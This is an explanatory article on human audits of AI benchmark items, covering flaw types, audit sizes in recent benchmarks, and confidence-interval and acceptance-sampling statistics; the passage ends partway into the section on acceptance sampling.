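# How many benchmark items human reviewers need to check, and what audits of 100 to 200 items reveal

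## What a human audit of a benchmark checks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to an AI model to measure what it can do. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), compares benchmarks to standardized tests. Every model gets the same questions, a fixed procedure marks the answers, and the result is usually a single percentage.

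Benchmarks contain mistakes. The official answer to a question may be wrong, the wording may allow two readings, or the marking program may reject a good answer. In a human audit, people read benchmark questions to find such mistakes or estimate how common they are. Since a benchmark can hold thousands of questions, its builders often have people check only a sample, commonly 100 or 200. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible and to compare automated scoring with human judgement on a representative sample. It does not specify how many items either check should cover. A sensible number depends on what can go wrong in an item and what the auditors want to find out.

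### From prompt to score

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, with everything needed to pose and score it. A plain question has three parts. The prompt is the text the model receives. The answer key is the answer the benchmark counts as correct. The grader decides whether a response is correct, and may be a program, a suite of software tests or another model.

In an invented item, the prompt reads, "A library charges a fine of 25 cents per day for each overdue book. Nadia returns three books, each four days late. How many dollars does she owe?" The answer key is 3. A model calculates that each book's fine is 1.00 dollar and ends its response with "Nadia owes 3.00 dollars." The grader, a short program, extracts the last number in the response, compares it numerically with the key, and awards one point because they are equal. It grades every other item the same way. If the benchmark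 has 1,000 items and the model gets 870 points, its score is 87%.

No person reads the response. When a program cannot check the answer, as with an essay, a second language model often grades it using a rubric that lists what a response must contain for each score.

The choice of grader can determine the result. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) gives the example of a model that looks at an industrial part and must say whether it is defective, with "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" as the options. The model may answer "No." in words, or reason correctly but run out of space before it names a letter. A strict grader marks both responses wrong. Another kind of grader ignores the text and takes the option to which the model assigns the higher probability. The researchers applied four scoring rules from published benchmarks to one rambling response and got contradictory verdicts. A human reader recorded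 that the model had given no answer, but none of the four rules produced that verdict. The benchmarks had passed peer review, but the reviewers had judged the datasets rather than the scoring rules.

Tasks for agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, have a fourth part, an environment, which is the set of files, databases, programs or websites the agent works in. The grader usually inspects the state of the environment after the agent finishes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of booking a flight. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

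Auditors have more to check when a task runs in an environment. *EnvOS* (2026), a framework for testing agents that operate computers, specifies a task by its environment, its initial state, the user's objective and the conditions that the end result must meet. *EnvOS* notes that a working environment does not prove that the agent can solve the task or that the grader classifies the result correctly. An auditor therefore has to try out the task and the grader as well as read them.

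### Four kinds of flaw

The library question can go wrong in each of the ways that an audit looks for.

| Flaw | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | The answer key is incorrect. | The key is 1, because the writer forgot two of the three books. |
| Ambiguous item | The prompt allows more than one reasonable answer, or omits something the solver needs, and the key accepts only one answer. | The prompt says "25 cents per day for overdue books", so both 1 and 3 are defensible. |
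| Grading fault | The grader rejects a correct response or accepts a wrong one. | The grader compares characters and rejects "3.00" because the key is "3". |
| Structural defect | The benchmark as a whole has a fault that need not show in any single item. | The library question appears 40 times, each time with a new name in place of Nadia. |

Some wrong answer keys are clerical errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes such errors in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, where the original source gives the answer as B, for example, but MMLU lists C. Other keys are wrong about the subject matter. One MMLU question asks how the purchase of an entertainment system made in China affects US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP). According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026),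 the keyed answer is that both fall, while all 12 models that Liang Yue and Eric Vance tested answered that net exports fall and GDP does not change. The models are right, because the import lowers net exports but the purchase raises consumption by the same amount, so GDP does not change. A reviewer who doesn't know some economics could easily accept that key.

Ambiguity is harder to define, since nearly every question leaves something unsaid. As a test, Anthropic suggests that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on whether a response passes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply a narrower rule to physics problems. They count a missing assumption as a flaw only if the solver needs it to determine the intended answer and cannot infer it unambiguously from the problem.

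The rejected "3.00" in the table resembles a real case. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about the price of popsicles and ice cream bars for which the grader accepted seven dollars written as 7 but rejected it written as 7.00. Ansari and colleagues found a subtler case in a problem about the tension in a rope. The model answered P/(3√6) and the key was √6·P/18. The two are equal, as multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 shows, but the grader gave no credit because it compared only their form. A reviewer who reads only the prompt and the key will miss both faults, because they appear only when the key is compared with a model's response. For this reason, Truong and colleagues say that grading problems take more resources to detect.

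Graders also pass responses that should fail. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow passengers to change, and the agent should recognise this. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model.

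Even a reviewer who reads an item carefully can miss structural defects. Truong and colleagues noticed that in several MMLU subjects, "All of the above" is usually correct when it appears, so a model can gain points by preferring it, even though each question may be sound on its own. Reviewers can miss duplicates for the same reason. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, reports ten pairs of identically worded questions in the MedBullets set, and four of the pairs also have identical answer choices.

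Some faults fit two rows of the table. Anthropic cites a finding from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a task asks the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, and the tests look in one particular place, a good script saved elsewhere fails. One auditor may call the prompt ambiguous and another may blame the grader. Fixing either would work, but the auditors' counts will differ unless they agree on a rule beforehand. Ansari and colleagues gave each case a single label by checking for errors in a fixed order. Their reviewers first judged the problem statement and the key, and labeled the case a benchmark error if either was defective. If both were sound, they looked at the model's answer and decided whether the model or the grader had made the mistake.

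### How flaws distort a score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of which have wrong answer keys, and no other flaws. A model that answers every question correctly matches 950 keys and scores 95%. A weaker model answers 930 of the 950 sound items correctly and gives the same wrong answer as the key on 40 of the other 50. It matches 970 keys and scores 97%, so it ranks above the first model even though it answered at most 940 questions correctly (author's own calculation).

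A model may reproduce a wrong key because its training data included the benchmark and its keys, or because it learned the same misconception that misled the question's writer. Wrong keys also limit the score a model can achieve in practice. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred AI models, puts this limit at about 96% for ArabicMMLU, an Arabic exam modelled on MMLU.

Wrong answer keys matter most for strong models, because they can account for a larger share of the few items those models fail. In the invented benchmark, a model that scores 60% fails 400 items, and wrong keys can account for at most 50 of them, or one in eight. A model that scores 94% fails only 60 items, and wrong keys may account for 50 of those, or five in six (author's own calculation).

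Flaws also change the ranking if they affect some models more than others, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Truong and colleagues report that the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second place on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, after other researchers revised the benchmark. *From Small to Large* found almost no change in order. Removing 125 medical questions with doubtful answer keys raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points, and the ranking changed only in that two tied models separated. An AI model flagged those questions, and the researchers released them for clinicians to review, so the list is provisional. The result is still plausible where every model knows the right answer and loses the same points to a wrong key. Such a uniform loss matters little for choosing between models, but it matters to someone who needs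 to know how often a model gets a medical question right.

### What the auditors want to know

People audit benchmarks to estimate the error rate, to decide whether to release the benchmark, and to find flaws to repair. Enough checking for one purpose can be far too little for another.

The error rate is the share of items with a flaw, under a stated definition of a flaw. Auditors who count only wrong answer keys will report a lower rate than those who also count ambiguous items. To estimate the rate without reading every item, auditors draw a random sample, which keeps them from favouring items that are short, easy or near the top of the file. In the simplest design, every item is equally likely to be chosen. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) randomly sampled 144 computer tasks from a collection that a program had generated for training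 agents, and found that eight, or about 6%, were invalid. Some had ambiguous descriptions or lacked information, and others required a function that the environment did not have.

Another random draw of 144 tasks might have turned up five invalid ones, or twelve. A confidence interval accounts for this variation by giving a range around the estimate, computed by a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. A larger sample generally gives a narrower range. The sampling fraction is the number of items reviewed divided by the number in the benchmark. A sample of 100 is 10% of a benchmark with 1,000 items and less than 1% of MMLU.

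Estimation also calls for reviewers with no stake in the result. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), which presents a group of Korean speech benchmarks, checked the quality of the released items directly instead of relying on construction statistics. Four bilingual annotators who had not helped build the benchmarks reviewed 360 items, with two annotators per item. The paper reports that 91.2% of the items were answerable.

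Deciding whether to release a benchmark requires only a yes or a no. Factories have long made such decisions by acceptance sampling, which passes or rejects a whole batch according to the number of faults in a sample. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards agency NIST, the US military tested bullets this way in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship. The agency stresses that the method is for judging whether a batch is acceptable, not for estimating its quality. A benchmark builder might decide in advance to release if reviewers find at most two flawed items in 100. If six of the first ten are flawed, the reviewers can stop, since the exact rate no longer matters. A benchmark close to the limit takes many more items to judge. Unlike testing a bullet, reading a benchmark item does not destroy it, so cost and time are the only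 obstacles to a full review, in which people examine every item.

Repair is the most demanding purpose of an audit, because reviewers can correct only the flaws they find. In the benchmark with 50 wrong keys among 1,000, a random sample of 100 contains five of them on average. Correcting those five leaves 45 and lowers the error rate from 5% to 4.5% (author's own calculation). Checking 100 items and fixing the flaws found can therefore support an estimate of the error rate, but it doesn't justify calling the whole benchmark verified. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on quality control, describes a more thorough practice for office records, in which staff who find too many faults in a sample may inspect every record from that period and redo the faulty ones.

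Reviewing a sample can lead to fixes for items outside it only when they share a fault with items in the sample. For example, if a reviewer sees from one response that the grader compares characters where it should compare numbers, one change to the grader can remove that fault from every item, including the 900 that nobody has read.

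## How many items benchmark builders have people check

Dataset builders have mostly chosen how many items to audit by habit. The best record of this habit is *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023), which collected 591 papers that introduced text datasets and noted how each team had controlled quality. The survey covers more than benchmarks, because many of the datasets are used to train models as well as to test them.

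Klie and colleagues took their papers from the November 2022 list on Papers With Code, a website where volunteers listed datasets with the papers that introduced them. They kept the text datasets whose papers had appeared in leading language processing venues. One of the three researchers read and labeled every paper, which took more than 100 hours. Because the selection favours popular datasets from selective venues, the researchers consider their figures optimistic.

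In 298 of the papers, people had labeled or written the data. Only 54 of these papers, or 18%, reported an error rate. Other teams may have checked their data without mentioning it, since the survey covers only what papers report. The collection contains 80 error rates, 64 of them from a subset of the data. The median subset had 200 items, and the mean was about 1,306 because a few teams checked far more. Teams often picked a round number such as 100 or 200, or a percentage such as 5%. Klie and colleagues found no paper that gave a reason, statistical or otherwise, for its sample size.

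Many teams also have several people label the same items to see how often they agree. When teams did this for only part of a dataset, the median size of that part was again 200 items.

The survey recommends inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller, and reporting a confidence interval with the error rate. This is based on a calculation that if 5% of items are wrong, a sample of 456 gives an estimate with a margin of about two percentage points either way. The median audit in the survey was less than half that size. As a warning, the survey cites TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations. Its builders estimated an error rate of 6.7% from 300 items, but a later full review by others found 23.9%.

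### Nine sets of items from 2025 and 2026

Practice varies across five recent projects. The first is *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU*, the Korean speech benchmarks whose 360-item audit appeared in the previous section. KVoiceBench and KOpenAudioBench are adapted from English benchmarks, and KMMAU contains questions about Korean recordings.

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tests whether language models know which questions they will get wrong and whether they act on that knowledge. Language models wrote its 5,000 multiple-choice questions. It also has 597 agent tasks that combine two skills and let the model answer, use a tool or hand the problem over. Another test has 220 tasks, half of which are based on a false premise.

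*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) converts six existing datasets into questions with more than one correct option. *FactoryBench* (2026) contains questions about sensor recordings from industrial robots, which a program generated from 21 templates. *AURA-EVAL* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) stops an agent partway through a task, at a point where the agent could do harm, and asks it for the next step. Language models produced most of these scenarios by editing existing ones.

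The table lists selected examples. It leaves out benchmarks whose builders had nobody check the items, so it cannot show how common such benchmarks are. "Stratified" means that the auditors sampled groups of items, such as subjects, separately. The sampling fractions are the author's own calculation.

| Benchmark | Total items | Items people checked | Sampling fraction | Reviewers per item | How chosen | Reported result | Interval beside the result |
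|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KVoiceBench | 7,306 | 180 | 2.5% | 2 | Stratified by subset | 92.1% answerable | No |
| KOpenAudioBench | 2,835 | 60 | 2.1% | 2 | Stratified by subset | 86.0% answerable | No |
| KMMAU | 2,204 | 120 | 5.4% | 2 | Stratified by skill and by how the item was made | 92.4% answerable | No |
| MIRROR, questions | 5,000 | 50 | 1.0% | 1 | Stratified, random | Person and program agree on 86.0% | No |
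| MIRROR, agent tasks | 597 | 50 | 8.4% | 1 | Stratified, random | Person and program agree on 98.0% | No |
| MIRROR, false premises | 220 | 220 | 100% | 1 | All | Person and program agree on 84.1% | Not needed |
| SATA-Bench | 1,650 before removals | 1,650 | 100% | 2, and a third for disputes | All | Faulty items removed, no rate | Not needed |
| FactoryBench | 69,691 | 102 | 0.15% | At least 1 | Spread over four levels of difficulty | Verified solutions, no rate | No rate |
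| AURA-Eval | 1,249 | 15 trial scenarios | Not applicable | 3 reviewers in all | Generated before the final run | Used to revise the method, no rate | No rate |

When these builders checked a sample, they seem to have chosen a number of items rather than a fraction of the benchmark. Wang drew 50 of the 5,000 questions and 50 of the 597 agent tasks, which is 1% of the first set and about 8% of the second. The Korean team sampled 180, 60 and 120 items from the three benchmarks, between 2% and 5% of each. The 102 solved items in *FactoryBench* are far less than 1% of the benchmark.

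Even a large human audit can include few items from the main part of a benchmark. Wang reports an audit of 420 items, of which 220 come from the test of false premises and only 50 from the experiment that uses all 5,000 questions. Five people also labeled a set of 600 items, but this was to measure how often they agreed with one another. All five agreed on 85.5% of the items.

The results in the table are not comparable either, because the reviewers answered different questions. The Korean reviewers judged whether an item contained enough evidence to determine the intended answer. An item passed only if both reviewers accepted it, so the true share of answerable items may be higher than the table shows. The MIRROR audit compared a person's labels with a program's. Wang counts one labeling error among the 420 items, for a published error rate of 0.24%. Another 40 disagreements were parsing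 errors, in which the program failed to extract the answer from a response. Counting those as grading faults would raise the rate to 41 in 420, or about 10% (author's own calculation).

### Machine-made, human-written and agent items

People checked the smallest share of items in the two large machine-generated sets, the MIRROR questions and FactoryBench. A program can add ten thousand items overnight, far more than a person can read in a day.

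The low fraction of items checked is less of a concern for FactoryBench because experts wrote its 21 templates by hand, and for most of them a rule computes the answer from labels on the recording. Each template yields about 3,300 items on average (author's own calculation), so an expert who finds a template sound has checked part of every item made from it, though a wrong label on a recording can still produce a wrong answer key.

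KMMAU offers some support for checking rule-made items more lightly. Its auditors accepted every item that a rule had built from facts about the speaker, such as age, and about 90% of the items made by each of the three other methods. The evidence is weak because the comparison splits 118 items among four methods.

None of the nine sets consists entirely of expert-written questions, but part of KMMAU comes close. For some items, one annotator listened to a recording and wrote a question, and a second annotator answered it from the audio alone. The item was kept only if the second annotator chose the intended answer and found no other option defensible. Even so, only 89.7% of these items passed the later audit. Some may have failed only because one doubtful reviewer was enough to fail an item, but a second reader during writing evidently does not remove the need for a later audit.

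People had also labeled most of the source data for SATA-Bench. Xu and colleagues found that some of the converted questions had no clearly correct answer, so they reviewed all 1,650.

In the agent benchmark AURA-Eval, people put most of their effort into the method and the grading. Six researchers looked at 45 early prototypes, eight reviewers examined groups of related scenarios, and three reviewers then went through 15 complete ones. They found that an edit meant to change one kind of risk sometimes changed another, and that some of the agent's earlier steps no longer fitted the edited story. Shang and colleagues tightened their rules in response and then generated the final scenarios.

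Three annotators also labeled each of 243 samples of model output to test whether the language models that grade the benchmark agree with people. The graders matched the human label on whether an action was safe in 66 of 84 cases, and the researchers give an interval of 69% to 86% for the agreement rate. They give no such interval for the soundness of the scenarios.

AURA-Eval is the only one of the five projects that limited its item audit to trial material. Such an audit can improve the generator, but it does not measure the error rate of the items the generator later produces. The Korean team avoided this problem by auditing released items.

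People reviewed every SATA-Bench question before release, and Xu and colleagues then removed the bad ones, but nobody drew a fresh sample to estimate how many errors remained. They report discarding 47 questions for ambiguity or disagreement and "an additional 46" for poor quality, which should leave 1,557, but the released benchmark has 1,604.

### Why the audits are small

Xu and colleagues paid their reviewers at least 35 dollars an hour and asked them to spend at least five minutes on each question, looking up unfamiliar terms and reading research papers where necessary. With two reviewers per question, the minimum costs are as follows (author's own calculation).

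| Items reviewed | Reviewer hours | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33 | 1,170 |
| 500 | 83 | 2,920 |
| 1,650 (all of SATA-Bench before removals) | 275 | 9,630 |
| 69,691 (all of FactoryBench) | 11,600 | 407,000 |

The last row explains why nobody reads all of FactoryBench. The first two rows give a weaker excuse for checking 200 items instead of the recommended 500. Checking the larger number takes about 50 more hours, which is a serious burden for a researcher working alone but a small one for a company with a large benchmark team. Harder items would raise all these figures. Each of the 102 solutions in *FactoryBench* comes with a derivation and a program that reproduces the answer, and checking both is unlikely to take only five minutes.

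Some checks are much cheaper. Before the review of answers, Xu and colleagues asked five people per question whether the text and the options were clearly written, at about a cent per judgement. A reader can often tell that a sentence is confusing without knowing the subject, whereas deciding whether a set of legal or biomedical labels is complete takes research.

For many benchmarks, few people can do that research, and even fewer of them had no part in building the benchmark. The Korean audit relied on four such outsiders. In MIRROR, one author did the 420-item audit without seeing the program's labels, to avoid being influenced by them.

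Even a specialist may be unable to tell whether an answer key is right. *FactoryBench* had a robotics expert answer 60 items with any tools except language models. The expert scored 0.96 and 0.98 out of 1 on the two easier levels, which suggests that the keys there are mostly sound. The expert scored only 0.63 on the third level, which asks what a robot's sensors would have recorded had something gone differently. *FactoryBench* attributes this score to a lack of suitable tools for such predictions, not to defective items. That may be correct, but defective items could also produce a low score, so the expert's answers are little help in judging the third level's keys.

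Builders also check few items by hand because they rely on automatic filters. In AURA-Eval, language models reviewed the scenarios at every stage of construction and kept an edited scenario only if a majority approved it. The Korean team used one language model to look for wrong answers in the English source questions and a second to confirm each correction. This found 221 errors. Human reviewers still rejected 8.8% of the items they audited after this filtering. Checking the English answers could not have caught some of these faults because they arose in later steps, including translation errors in 2.8% of audited items and speech-synthesis faults in 1.1%.

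Wang kept a multiple-choice question only if at least two of three language models chose the same answer as correct. That removes many bad questions, but models that share a misconception can agree on a wrong answer. Wang warns that errors may remain and advises users to check a sample themselves before relying on the questions for anything important.

In MIRROR, another model examined the 297 agent tasks that are the same for every tested model and flagged 54 (18%) as possibly faulty. Wang kept all 297 in the main analysis. The human audit of 50 agent tasks found one ambiguous case and no genuine labeling errors, but because it sampled tasks at random and compared labels, it does not show whether the flags were right. Reading the 54 flagged tasks would have taken about as long as the audit and shown how many were faulty.

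## How sample size limits what an audit can say

Ten flawed items in a random sample of 200 suggest an error rate of 5%, but the true rate may be 3% or 8%. Auditors can calculate a plausible range for the true rate if reviewers judge every item correctly, every item was equally likely to be sampled, and flaws in different items are independent. Real audits often meet none of these conditions, because reviewers make mistakes, stratified samples may need weights, and items built from one template tend to share faults. The calculated range therefore shows only the uncertainty that would remain in the best case.

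### The binomial model

Suppose a benchmark has an error rate p and is so large that taking out a few items leaves the rate unchanged. Drawing an item is then like tossing a biased coin that lands on "flawed" with probability p. The chance that a sample of n items contains exactly k flawed ones is

P(X = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where X is the number of flawed items in the sample and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The rest of the formula is the chance of any one particular sequence with k flawed and n − k sound items.

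With an error rate of 5% and a sample of 100, the formula gives an 18% chance of finding exactly five flawed items. About 90% of samples contain two to eight. Nearly 4% contain one or none (author's own calculation). A builder who drew one of those samples would report an error rate of 0% or 1% when the true rate is 5%.

### Why the textbook interval fails

Auditors have to reason in the other direction, from the sample to the benchmark. Introductory textbooks offer a simple formula for a 95% confidence interval, often called the Wald interval:

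r ± 1.96 · √(r(1 − r)/n)

Here r is the error rate in the sample. The formula assumes that r follows a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. This assumption is a poor fit for error counts, which are usually close to zero and cannot be negative. For two errors in 100 items, the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%. For no errors, the square root is zero and the interval shrinks to 0%, wrongly implying that the 100 checked items prove the other 14,000 are free of errors (author's own calculation).

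Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often this interval contains the true rate. It should do so in 95% of samples. When the true rate is 0.5%, the share climbs to 94.5% as the sample grows to 591 items, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because, at 591 items, a sample with one error gives an interval that just reaches 0.5%. At 592, it stops just short, so the interval misses the true rate in every sample with one error, about 15% of all samples (author's own calculation).

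This 95% interval is less reliable for smaller audits. If 1% of a benchmark's items are flawed, 37% of samples of 100 contain no flawed items and produce an interval from zero to zero, which excludes the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only 63% of the time (author's own calculation).

Textbooks warn about this, often with a rule that the sample should be large enough to expect at least five errors and five sound items. Brown and colleagues show that the rule is too weak, since even when a sample meets it, the interval may contain the true error rate less than 88% of the time.

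### Exact intervals

C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published an alternative in 1934. Statisticians call their interval exact because it uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Suppose an audit finds five flawed items in 100. The lower limit of the Clopper-Pearson interval is 1.6%, the rate at which a sample of 100 would contain five or more flawed items only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 11.3%, the rate at which a sample would contain five or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

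The table gives exact 95% intervals for four sample sizes (author's own calculation).

| Items reviewed | No errors | 2% errors | 5% errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% to 7.1% | 0.1% to 10.6% | 1.3% to 16.5% (for 3 errors, or 6%) | 3.3% to 21.8% |
| 100 | 0% to 3.6% | 0.2% to 7.0% | 1.6% to 11.3% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| 200 | 0% to 1.8% | 0.5% to 5.0% | 2.4% to 9.0% | 6.2% to 15.0% |
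| 500 | 0% to 0.7% | 1.0% to 3.6% | 3.3% to 7.3% | 7.5% to 13.0% |

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many items, because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. At an observed error rate of 10%, increasing the sample from 50 items to 200 cuts the width from 18.5 percentage points to 8.8. The intervals also extend further above the observed rate than below it. If an audit finds errors in 2 of 100 items, the true rate can be at most 2 percentage points lower than the observed 2%, but it could be more than three times as high.

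The exact interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but this guarantee makes it wider than necessary for most true rates, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". For samples of more than 40, they recommend the Agresti-Coull interval, which at the 95% level amounts to adding two flawed and two sound items to the count and then using the textbook formula. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the exact interval's extra width and the extra items it requires.

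Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend exact intervals anyway, because they would rather check slightly too many items than too few. For an ordinary audit, the choice between exact and Agresti-Coull intervals makes little difference, and either is far better than reporting no interval. With five errors in 100 items, the exact interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3% and the Agresti-Coull interval from about 1.9% to 11.5% (author's own calculation).

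A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. The TACRED builders' estimate of 6.7%, from 300 items, has an exact interval of about 4% to 10% (author's own calculation), far below the 23.9% found in the later full review. A random sample of 300 would almost never be that far off by chance, so the two reviews must have differed in how they chose items, what they counted as an error or how well they spotted errors. Reviewing a larger sample in the same way would have narrowed the interval without correcting the estimate.

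### The number of items matters more than the fraction

Reviewers do not normally check the same item twice, so each flawed item they draw leaves one fewer behind. The hypergeometric distribution takes this into account. If a benchmark has N items, of which D are flawed, the chance that a sample of n contains exactly k flawed ones is

P(X = k) = C(D, k) · C(N − D, n − k) / C(N, n)

The numerator is the number of samples with k flawed and n − k sound items, and the denominator is the number of all possible samples. If n equals N, the sample is the whole benchmark, so k must equal D.

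Under this model the sample's error rate varies less than the binomial formula implies. Its standard deviation shrinks by a factor called the finite-population correction:

√((N − n)/(N − 1))

The table applies the correction to samples of 200 items from two benchmarks, each with a true error rate of 5%. The margin is 1.96 standard deviations either way (author's calculation).

| | 200 items from 1,000 | 200 items from 15,000 |
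|---|---|---|
| Sampling fraction | 20% | 1.3% |
| Correction factor | 0.895 | 0.993 |
| Margin of error | 2.7 points | 3.0 points |

The sampling fraction is fifteen times as large in the smaller benchmark, but the margin is only a tenth narrower. The margin would still be 3.0 points in an infinitely large benchmark. Klie and colleagues computed an exact hypergeometric interval for 200 items from 1,000 and found nearly the same margin, 2.75 points.

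Rules such as "check 10% of the items" therefore give very uneven protection. *Acceptance Sampling*, a chapter of the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, describes factories that inspected a fixed percentage of each batch and accepted it if they found no faults. With 10% samples, a batch in which 4% of the pieces are faulty passes 81% of the time if it has 50 pieces, 42% of the time if it has 200, and less than 2% of the time if it has 1,000. This is because the inspectors check five pieces in the smallest batch and 100 in the largest.

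Checking a fixed number of items gives much steadier protection. The US Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) is meant to give 90% confidence of rejecting batches with 10% or more defective items. Its first sample is 32 items for batches of 151 to 400, and only 52 for batches of more than 100,000.

The same holds for the survey's calculation that 456 items give a margin of error of two percentage points when 5% of items are wrong. The correction lowers that number as follows (author's own calculation).

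| Items in the benchmark | Items needed for a margin of two points |
|---|---|
| 200 | 140 |
| 500 | 239 |
| 1,000 | 314 |
| 5,000 | 419 |
| 15,000 | 443 |
| 100,000 | 455 |

For a benchmark of 200 items, checking a sample instead of the whole set would save reviewers only 60 items. That saving hardly justifies the uncertainty, so the builders may as well check everything. Beyond a few thousand items, the size of the benchmark has almost no effect on how many items reviewers need to check.

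*A web-based tool to design and analyze single- and double-stage acceptance sampling* (Luca, Vandercappellen and Claes, 2019) uses the binomial formula when the sample is less than a tenth of the batch, which covers most audits of large benchmarks. The right model also depends on what the audit is about. According to SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans*, the hypergeometric model suits a single batch of limited size, and the binomial model suits an ongoing series from the same process. For example, if a program generates 1,000 items and people review all of them correctly, there is no sampling error for those 1,000. But they are a sample of what the program can produce, so the binomial model applies to any claim about the next 1,000.

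### The chance of meeting a rare flaw

Many auditors want to know which kinds of flaw a benchmark contains, and for that they need to see each kind at least once. If a flaw affects a share p of the items, a random item is free of it with probability 1 − p, and all n items in a sample are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting the flaw at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

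The table gives this chance for several samples, and the number of items needed to raise it to 95% (author's own calculation).

| Share of items with the flaw | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items | 500 items | Items for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 39% | 2,995 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 63% | 92% | 598 |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 87% | 99% | 299 |
| 2% | 64% | 87% | 98% | over 99% | 149 |
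| 5% | 92% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 59 |

An audit of 100 or 200 items is a good way to find common flaws. If a grader rejects every answer with a decimal point and one item in 20 has such an answer, reviewers who compare answer keys with model responses will almost certainly find the problem. They will probably miss a flaw that affects one item in 1,000. In a benchmark of 15,000 items, a sample of 200 would include none of the 15 flawed items about four times out of five.

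Even when a sample contains no flaws, the benchmark may have some, and the same formula gives an upper limit on their rate. If 3% of items were flawed, a sample of 100 would contain no flaws just under 5% of the time, so auditors who find none in 100 items can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a certain complication. If none of n patients has had it, and n is above 30, the upper limit on its rate is 3/n. For an audit that finds no flaws, the limit is 3% after 100 items, 1.5% after 200 and 0.6% after 500.

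This bound is lower than the 3.6% in the earlier table because it assigns the whole 5% risk of error to the possibility that the true rate is above the bound. A two-sided interval assigns half of that risk to the possibility that the true rate is below the lower limit, which cannot happen when the lower limit is zero. If reviewers find no flaws in a sample of 100 items from a benchmark of 14,000, the bound still allows for about 400 flawed items in the whole benchmark (author's own calculation).

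Small samples weaken two audit results from the previous section. Wang found no genuine labeling errors among 50 of MIRROR's 597 agent tasks, but that result would not be surprising even if more than 30 of the 597 had such errors. The KMMAU audit found no failures among rule-made items, but it checked only about 30 of them if it was split equally among the four methods. No failures in 30 items is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, nearly the rate of the other methods (author's own calculation).

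### What 200 items cannot support

A sample of 200 items is too small to show reliably which of MMLU's 57 subjects have many mistakes, because it contains only 3.5 items per subject on average. If reviewers find one flawed item among four on virology, the exact interval for virology's error rate runs from 0.6% to 81%. If they find none, the rate could still be as high as 53%. Even if all subjects were the same size, a simple random sample of 200 would on average miss one or two subjects entirely (author's own calculation).

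Reviewing 100 items in each subject means checking 5,700 items, about 40% of the exam. Each subject would then have an interval like those in the second row of the first table, narrow enough to pick out a subject with 30% errors but not to rank most subjects. The 200-item audit supports only a statement about MMLU as a whole, or perhaps about two or three large groups of subjects.

Even 200 items from each of two benchmarks may be too few to show which has the higher error rate. Suppose auditors find ten errors in one sample of 200 and 20 in the other. The second has twice the observed error rate, but the exact intervals, 2.4% to 9.0% and 6.2% to 15.0%, overlap. Because two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is statistically significant, auditors should also calculate an interval for the difference itself. The usual approximate 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 10.1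 percentage points, which just includes zero, so the audits do not firmly establish that the second benchmark is worse (author's own calculation).

If two benchmarks have true error rates of 5% and 10%, auditing 200 items from each will find a statistically significant difference only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 435 items from each benchmark (author's own calculation). With 200 items each, the worse benchmark will usually show more errors. That may be enough for someone who has to choose between the two, but it is weak support for a published claim that one has a lower error rate.

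### Accepting or rejecting a benchmark

For the decision whether to release a benchmark, Klie and colleagues propose acceptance sampling, which forces the builder to choose four numbers in advance.

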